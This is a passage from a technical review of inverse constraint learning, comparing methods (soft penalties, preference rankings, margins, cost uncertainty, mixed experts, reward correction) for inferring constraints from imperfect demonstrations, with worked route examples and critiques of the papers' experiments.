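where R_N is the known nominal reward and R_R is the penalty, which they call the residual reward. Each reward is a weighted sum of features. In the 9-by-9 grid, there are again 92 features, although a label for uncoloured cells takes the place of distance.

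The likelihood has no zeros for violations because every trajectory keeps a weight of exp(R_C). To maximise it, the method adjusts each feature's penalty in proportion to

expected count under the current model − average count in the demonstrations.

The penalty rises if the model predicts the feature more often than it appears in the demonstrations, and falls if the model predicts it less often. A single violation in the demonstrations lowers the final penalty but does not eliminate it.

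If penalties cannot be negative, the values that best fit the 100 recorded trips are zero for X and about 6.1 for Y. The penalty for W has no finite best value because the driver never goes there, so it keeps rising for as long as training continues. These penalties match the correct rules, but Y and W differ in severity only because the driver slipped once and entered Y.

To compare their method with Scobee and Sastry's, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a probability that the feature is a constraint:

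1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ)/σ)).

The scale σ combines the spread of the nominal rewards with that of the learned rewards. A penalty equal to σ gives a 50% probability that a feature is a constraint, but a penalty of zero still gives 27%. Read literally, these probabilities imply about 25 expected constraints among 92 features with no penalty, so it is better to treat them as scores.

Glazier and colleagues first used the grid world from Scobee and Sastry's experiment, which has hard constraints and deterministic moves, and drew ten independent sets of 100 demonstrations. They got the best results by treating every score of at least 0.6 as a hard constraint. With that threshold, their predictions matched the demonstrations about as closely as Scobee and Sastry's did, with comparable or fewer false positives. Glazier and colleagues chose the threshold on the same grid, so the method might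 do less well elsewhere.

For soft constraints, they used random grids with six constrained cells and a penalty of 50 for each violation. In one version, actions failed 10% of the time and produced a random move. The method almost never added constraints that were absent from the true model. But they counted an error only if a feature's score exceeded its true value by more than a chosen margin, and they highlighted the margin that gave the fewest errors.

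Each straight move in these grids carries a penalty of 4, so a detour of 12 extra straight moves is penalized less than one violation. The simulated agents would seldom have chosen to break a constraint, and most violations in their demonstrations probably came from failed actions. Glazier and colleagues also compared their method with Scobee and Sastry's only on demonstrations without violations. Their experiments therefore don't measure how much a soft constraint helps when a few demonstrators deliberately break a rule.

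In a third test, they learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid and used them as the starting point for learning from 50 more on another. Across 50 repetitions, this gave higher rewards and a closer match to the new demonstrations than starting from scratch. The constrained cells were in different places on the second grid, so the benefit must have come from the learned penalties on moves and colours. The comparison favours transfer, however, because transfer used twice as many demonstrations in total.

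### Ranking the runs

If someone can label the bad runs, there is no need to throw them away. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, ask a person to sort demonstrations into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Their method, preference-based BICRL (PBICRL), looks for penalties that explain the ranking. The probability that run i ranks above run j is

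exp(βr̄ᵢ − m) / [exp(βr̄ᵢ − m) + exp(βr̄ⱼ)],

where r̄ is a run's average reward per step, including penalties, and m is a margin. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all pairs of runs from different groups. With m = 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise preferences.

The margin makes it possible to learn how serious a violation is. Without it, a difference of 10 in βr̄ already gives a probability of 0.99995 for the correct order, so a difference of 100 can hardly improve the fit. A positive margin reduces the better run's advantage, so the learned penalties must separate the groups more widely to give the same probability.

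Each feature has a penalty and a binary switch that marks whether it is a constraint. At each step, the algorithm flips one switch or adjusts one penalty. It keeps every change that raises the likelihood, and keeps a change that lowers it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. No step requires a policy or a partition function, because the likelihood depends only on the rewards of the recorded runs.

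The drawback of this speed is that PBICRL compares only runs that took place, whereas the maximum-likelihood method learns from options the agent passed up. On the five-route map, PBICRL would compare each of the 99 good trips with the one bad trip. A penalty at X would explain the ranking just as well as one at Y, and there would be no evidence of a ban at W, since no trip went there. Applying the original method to only the good trips would reveal both real bans.

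Averaging the reward also dilutes brief violations. A single penalty of 100 in a 500-step run lowers the average by only 0.2.

In the first experiment, a simulated point moved towards a goal past two regions that carried true penalties of 10 and 100. Three groups of 60 demonstrations each gave 10,800 comparisons. With all margins set to zero, PBICRL identified both constraints. A version without the switches assigned penalties to two harmless features.

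Papadimitriou and Brown then added feedback that the gap between bad and very bad runs was about four times the gap between good and bad ones. They tried several sets of margins and kept those that reproduced this ratio, which brought the penalties closer to their true values. The ratio matched the simulation's true rewards, but a real person would have to estimate it and might find that harder than sorting runs into groups.

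They also tested PBICRL on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, where the task was to find the position beyond which the robot was penalized. They compared it with inverse constraint learning (ICL), a method by Gaurav and colleagues that limits expected cost.

| Robot | Mean squared error, ICL | Mean squared error, PBICRL | Running time, ICL | Running time, PBICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
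| HalfCheetah | 69.74 | 0.073 | 20,650 s | 3,298 s |
| Ant | 103.37 | 0.20 | 22,703 s | 3,165 s |

ICL tended to place the constraint close to where the runs began. PBICRL was also six to seven times faster, rounded up to "an order of magnitude" in the paper. But PBICRL received 100 runs labelled good and 100 labelled bad, while ICL received 200 supposedly good runs, some of which broke the constraint. The labels alone give a strong hint about the constraint's position, because only the bad runs go beyond it. The comparison therefore reflects the value of the labels at least as much as that of the algorithm.

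Papadimitriou and Brown write that earlier methods can't infer constraints that differ in severity. They don't discuss Glazier and colleagues' method, which learns a separate penalty for each feature and can in principle learn these penalties without labels.

### When the reward outweighs the penalty

All three methods tolerate violations by penalizing them, and a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Suppose the driver on the five-route map has a delivery that adds 8 units of reward to route 1, which goes through Y. With the penalty of 6.8 learned from the 100 trips, the model predicts that the driver will take route 1 on 89% of trips. The equivalent lapse model, with absolute bans and an error rate of 1 in 90, predicts route 1 on 1.1% of trips.

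The two models fit the original record equally well, so we can't tell from it which prediction is right. We could tell from trips where breaking the rule brings a larger reward. On those trips, violations should stay at about 1% if they are lapses, but become more common if the driver is weighing the rule against the reward.

Some rules work like penalties. Glazier and colleagues give the example of a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. A model that treats the limit as absolute would wrongly predict that the driver obeys it. For a rule against hitting pedestrians, however, a learned penalty might be high enough to prevent violations on every recorded journey but too low on a journey where breaking the rule would bring an unusually large reward.

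An observer can assume a finite penalty for violations when inferring constraints from imperfect demonstrations, then make constraints absolute when planning for a robot. The finite penalty lets the observer infer a real constraint even if one demonstration breaks it. Absolute constraints prevent the robot from committing a violation whenever the reward outweighs the penalty. Someone still has to decide which constraints to make absolute, and demonstrations of ordinary trips give little guidance on that.

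## Suboptimal demonstrators and wrongly specified rewards

A single violation can hide a real constraint. The observer can also infer a constraint that doesn't exist. This can happen by chance when there are few demonstrations, but it can also happen with many if the observer is wrong about what the agent wants or how well it chooses. The observer infers a constraint because the agent doesn't use an attractive option, but such an option can go unused for other reasons.

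### A cost missing from the reward

Suppose a driver can take a fast road, with a reward of −2, or a slow road, with a reward of −3. With β = 1, the maximum-entropy model predicts that the driver will take the fast road on

exp(−2) / [exp(−2) + exp(−3)] = 73%

of trips. But this driver dislikes the fast road, perhaps because of its lorries, and the dislike is worth 4 units of reward. The road's real reward to the driver is −6, which reduces its share of trips to 4.7%. Nothing forbids the road, yet the chance that the driver won't use it in 20 trips is 0.953^20, or 0.38.

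If that happens, a ban on the fast road is consistent with every trip. The ban eliminates 73% of the probability mass and so raises the log-likelihood by 1.31 nats per trip, well above Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1. Over 20 trips, the ban makes the record about 250 billion times as probable. An observer who gave the ban a prior probability of one in a million would be almost certain of it after seeing the record.

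That figure compares the ban only with the observer's own model, which leaves out the dislike. If the model included a dislike worth 4, the record would have a probability of 0.38 without the ban and 1 with it, so the ban would make the record only 2.6 times as likely.

More data would eventually correct the mistake, because this driver takes the fast road about once in 21 trips and one such trip rules out the ban. If the dislike were worth 10, the driver would take the fast road about once in 8,100 trips. Ruling out the ban doesn't fix the reward, so the model goes back to predicting the fast road on 73% of trips.

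### Random imprecision and a wrong β

The maximum-entropy model accounts for random lapses. If a driver picks the better road only 73% of the time and β is set correctly, the model allows for the trips by the slow road, and permitted options appear in the record about as often as it predicts. If β is wrong, they may appear more or less often than predicted.

If β is too high, the observer overestimates how reliably the driver chooses better routes. Suppose there are 100 routes, one slightly better than the other 99, and the observer's β gives the best route a probability of 0.5. If the driver's real β is half as large, that route's probability is only 9%. The chance that the driver never takes it in 20 trips is then 15%, but the observer calculates it as one in a million.

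If the observer assumes too low a β, poor options look forbidden. A very careful driver on the two-road map might have a β of 5 and take the slow road on only 0.7% of trips, but an observer who assumes a β of 1 expects 27%. There is an 87% chance that the driver never takes the slow road in 20 trips. If that happens, adding a ban on the slow road raises the log-likelihood by 0.31 nats per trip, and the observer concludes that the road is closed when the driver just had no reason to use it.

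Estimating β from the demonstrations doesn't help with the disliked road, because no permitted value of β can describe a driver who consistently prefers the lower-reward option. When all 20 trips use the slow road, the best-fitting β is zero, which gives each road a probability of one half. Banning the fast road still raises the log-likelihood by 0.69 nats per trip.

A similar problem occurs in reward learning. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study several imperfect demonstrators whose maximum suboptimality the observer knows. They keep every reward consistent with all these limits. They construct datasets on which this approach has arbitrarily small error, while the error of a maximum-entropy estimator with a fixed β for each demonstrator stays above some constant. These datasets are worst cases, and the result concerns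 inferred rewards, but it shows that knowing how good each demonstrator is may not be enough if the observer has to express that knowledge as a β.

### Habit and ignorance

A driver who doesn't know about the fast road will always take the slow one. The model treats each trip as a new choice between two roads the driver knows, so more trips by that driver make the false conclusion that the fast road is banned look better supported instead of correcting it.

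Suppose one driver in 20 doesn't know about the fast road, and the observer's prior probability of a closure is 1%. If the road is open, a randomly chosen driver has about a 5% chance of making 20 slow trips in a row, almost entirely because the driver may not know about the fast road. After 20 such trips, the probability of a closure is therefore only about 17%. The confidence formula, which assumes independent choices, would put it very close to 100%.

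Twenty trips by 20 different drivers would be much better evidence if each driver's ignorance were independent of the others'. The record would then be about 20 billion times as probable with a closure as without one. But if all the drivers use a navigation app that omits the road, they share the same ignorance, and their trips are little better evidence than one driver's.

### Drivers with different aims

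When an observer pools drivers with different aims, an ordinary option can look forbidden, even if every driver knows all the roads. Suppose half the drivers care only about scenery and half only about speed. Road A scores 6 for scenery and 0 for speed, road C scores 0 for scenery and 6 for speed, and road B scores 3 for each. With β = 1, drivers in both groups take road B on only 4.7% of trips.

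An observer who gives scenery and speed equal weight in a single reward values all three roads equally and predicts road B on a third of trips. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the exponentiated reward of B is always the geometric mean of those of A and C. If A and C are equally common, the model must therefore predict that B is just as common. The probability that 20 trips all miss B is 0.38. If they do, a ban on B raises the log-likelihood by 0.41 nats per trip. With a separate reward for each group, the gain would be 0.05, and the ban would fail the usual threshold.

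| Cause | Unused option | Share the model predicts | Real share | Chance that 20 trips miss it | Gain from the false ban, nats per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β too high | best of 100 routes | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| β too low | slow road | 0.27 | 0.007 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Ignorance | fast road | 0.73 | 0 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Missing cost | fast road | 0.73 | 0.047 | 0.38 | 1.31 |
| Mixed aims | road B | 0.33 | 0.047 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

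### Allowing a margin

One response is to infer a constraint only when an option the demonstrator didn't use was better by a clear margin. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) assumes that every demonstration obeys the constraints and falls short of the best permitted trajectory by at most a fraction δ. If demonstrated paths are at most 10% longer than the shortest permitted path, then any path more than about 9% shorter than a demonstration must break a constraint.

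With a margin, the observer doesn't need to know why the demonstrator's choice was suboptimal. On the two-road map, the slow road has a cost of 3 and the fast one a cost of 2. An observer who allows for choices with costs up to 50% above the best would have no reason to suspect that the fast road is closed, whether the driver dislikes it or has never heard of it, but would also miss a real closure.

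On the five-route map, the exponentiated rewards are 5 for routes 1 and 2, 4 for routes 3 and 4, and 2 for route 5. Route 5's reward is therefore about 0.92 below that of routes 1 and 2, and 0.69 below that of routes 3 and 4. With an allowance of 0.8, only routes 1 and 2 must contain a banned place, which could be explained by either a ban on X or bans on both Y and W. With an allowance of 1, the ten trips can be explained without any bans.

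Peng and Billard build the margin into a method that needs no list of candidate constraints:

1. Train a policy that respects the constraint learned so far, and sample trajectories from the demonstrations' starting points.
2. Keep the trajectories that beat the corresponding demonstration by the margin.
3. In these trajectories, mark every state that is further than a distance d_r from the nearest demonstrated states as forbidden.
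4. Train a neural network to separate the marked states from the demonstrated ones. Then repeat, keeping the marked states from earlier rounds.

Their formula for step 2 keeps a trajectory τ if (1 − δ)r(τ) is at least the demonstration's reward. This works only for positive rewards. In their three-dimensional reaching task, the reward is minus the path length and δ is 0.03, so the formula as printed would keep paths up to 3% longer than the demonstration, which give no evidence of a constraint.

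The margin doesn't justify step 3 either, because a trajectory with too much reward may also contain permitted states that are far from any demonstration. In the reaching task, a simulated robot arm had to avoid tall cylinders. From ten demonstrations, the method found 94% of the forbidden region, but only 48% of what it marked as forbidden was actually forbidden. The resulting policy violated the true constraint on only 0.5% of its steps, so a policy can have a low violation rate even when many of the inferred constraints are false.

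The method was more accurate when inferring speed limits from 30 demonstrations. The overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions, divided by their combined area, was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for the neural network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Its policy violated the limits on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28% for the neural network method. It is hard to judge the margin's effect from these results, because Peng and Billard set δ to 0 in one of the two reaching tasks and 0.03 in the other.

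### Leaving the cost uncertain

An observer who suspects that the reward omits something can treat part of it as unknown. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, look for every combination of cost and constraint that would make the demonstrations locally optimal. They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For a cost c and one unknown constraint g(x) ≤ 0, these are

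∇c(x) + λ∇g(x) = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and λg(x) = 0.

If the path x doesn't touch the constraint, λ is zero and no small change to the path can lower its cost. If x does touch the constraint, some small changes may still lower the cost, but the constraint blocks them. Known constraints, such as the dynamics, add similar terms.

The method reports a state as unsafe only if every combination that fits the demonstrations makes it unsafe. Suppose the driver on the two-road map always takes the better road, and the observer thinks the fast road might have a hidden penalty of up to 4. A penalty above 1 would explain why the driver takes the slow road even if the fast road is open, so the observer can't conclude that the fast road is closed. If the penalty can't exceed 0.5, the driver's choice can only be explained by the fast road being closed.

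Chou and colleagues prove that the reported unsafe region lies inside the true one, so the method infers no false constraints. The proof assumes that the demonstrations are locally optimal, that the true constraint belongs to the family the observer considers, and that the true cost is among the permitted costs. An observer who is unsure how much the driver values time, but doesn't consider lorries, can still infer a false ban. For suboptimal demonstrations, they relax the conditions, and the guarantee no longer holds.

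Uncertainty about the cost can only reduce what the observer can prove, but the number of unknown weights matters less than the behaviour they allow. In one example, two demonstrations went round a box. The method could prove nothing when there were two unknown cost weights, each between −5 and 5, because a demonstrator with negative weights might want a long path. It recovered the box exactly when there were 20 unknown weights, all known to be positive.

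In a larger test, six simulated quadcopter flights were enough to infer limits on position, tilt, speed and control, with 23 unknown constraint parameters. The method was given only a range of 0.01 to 3 for each of six cost weights, whose true value was 1. It did about as well as Chou and colleagues' 2019 method on some of the simpler limits and better on the position constraints, even though the older method was given the exact cost. The uncertainty was fairly mild, however, because all the permitted costs penalised movement. A separate test used imperfect demonstrations by people controlling a robot arm in virtual reality, but the method was given the cost. Combining imperfect demonstrations with an uncertain cost would be a harder test than either.

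### Separate rewards for separate experts

Shah and colleagues tackle mixed aims with a method they call Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI). It assumes K types of expert, each with its own reward weights, who are all subject to the same hard constraints. The observer doesn't know which expert produced which trajectory, so the method alternates between three calculations:

1. For each trajectory, estimate the probability that it came from each type of expert, given the current weights and constraints.
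2. Adjust each type's reward weights to fit the trajectories, counting each trajectory in proportion to that probability.
3. Greedily add bans on unvisited states for as long as each one raises the likelihood of the whole mixture by more than a threshold.

MOCI was tested on a 25-cell grid with ten trajectories from an expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks. Neither expert could enter water. The mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027 for MOCI, 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood baseline that takes the reward as given, and 0.36 for the neural network method. If every cell counts as either forbidden or permitted, these errors mean that MOCI misclassified fewer than one cell on average and the maximum-likelihood baseline about six.

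Shah and colleagues' ablation suggests that the separate rewards account for little of this improvement. They ran MOCI on the same kind of mixed data with only one type of expert, repeating the comparison 50 times. The average error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, a difference smaller than the standard error of either average. The version with two types fitted the trajectories slightly better, but it was hardly better at finding constraints. Most of the advantage over the baseline probably comes from learning the reward instead of assuming it. Shah and colleagues don't say which of the two experts' rewards they gave the baseline, and neither reward would have suited all 20 trajectories.

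Mixed aims cause a false ban on the three-road map because both groups pass up the same compromise. The test grid may have had few cells that offered such a compromise, so the result doesn't show that mixed aims are harmless.

MOCI also produced false constraints on cells that neither expert visited. Shah and colleagues warn that a low threshold can lead to a hard constraint on a tile that the experts merely disliked. They describe setting the threshold as arguably the most critical step, and the user must also choose the number of expert types.

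Learning the reward along with the constraints makes the two harder to tell apart, because a large enough learned penalty fits the demonstrations as well as a hard constraint does. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) accepts this overlap and divides the learned reward into a task part and a residual penalty, so that the penalty can be reused with new objectives. It may then be unnecessary to infer a hard constraint at all.

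### Correcting the reward instead

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary reward learning is enough. The usual neural network approach solves three nested problems:

max over c, max over λ, min over π of [J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)].

Here J(π, f) is the expected total of f under policy π, π_E is the demonstrator's policy, r is the known reward and c is the learned cost. The middle problem sets the multiplier λ, which weights the cost against the reward.

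In this expression, λ and c appear only as a product. Hugessen and colleagues prove that if every multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed, searching over λ is unnecessary, and the observer can learn the product directly as a correction to the known reward. The proof doesn't cover costs that can only be 0 or 1, so it doesn't apply to a list of hard bans.

Hugessen and colleagues compared the simplified approach with the three-level method on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay on one side of a line. A basic version of the simplified approach broke the constraint less often and earned similar or higher rewards before the first violation. An improved version also earned significantly more. The most useful change was to penalise any cost that the network assigned to demonstrated states, without capping its costs elsewhere. The two approaches used different reinforcement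 learning algorithms, and results varied a lot between runs, so Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that reward learning is always better.

Yue and colleagues accept that a reward correction is easier to learn. They derive upper bounds on the number of samples each approach needs. Apart from constants that depend on the problem, the bound for constraint inference is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Since these are upper bounds, they don't prove that constraint inference needs that many more samples.

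Yue and colleagues object that a reward correction acts as a finite penalty, which a higher reward in a new environment can outweigh. For hard constraints, they prove that an inferred cost function keeps the agent out of any state-action pair that is both forbidden and tempting in the original environment and in the new one. They also derive conditions under which a reward correction fails to do this. For soft constraints, the cost function has no such guarantee either, although they argue that it still handles changes in the reward better than a correction does.

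The test used four grid worlds. In the new version of each grid, moves went astray twice as often and the reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the grid. Policies based on the correction learned faster in the original grids but entered forbidden cells in the new ones. Policies based on the inferred costs stopped entering those cells as learning proceeded. Raising the goal reward is the kind of change that should make a fixed penalty fail, so the test illustrates the theory well but doesn't show how often corrections would fail in practice.

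Malik and colleagues had already found that constraints learned from one agent could help others. They used a constraint learned from a simulated four-legged robot to train a point-shaped robot with a different reward, and a version of the original robot with two legs disabled. Both reached expert-level performance. With constraints from two simpler methods, they earned less than agents trained with no constraint. The true constraint was the same for all the robots, so a constraint learned from one could apply to the others.

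The disagreement is narrow because the two papers reuse what was learned in different ways. Yue and colleagues add the learned correction unchanged to the new reward. Hugessen and colleagues propose using the learned function as a cost in the new environment, with a limit on its total and a newly fitted λ. If a higher reward makes the agent exceed the limit, λ rises until the agent stays within it. This should avoid the failure in Yue and colleagues' example if the learned function is close to zero wherever the agent is allowed to go. Otherwise, a strict limit would turn small errors in the function into false constraints.

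Both papers also assume that the known reward is complete and that a constraint explains any behaviour the reward does not. If the driver on the two-road map only dislikes lorries, a correction of 4 describes that dislike accurately, but the ban will give the wrong prediction when an accident blocks the slow road.
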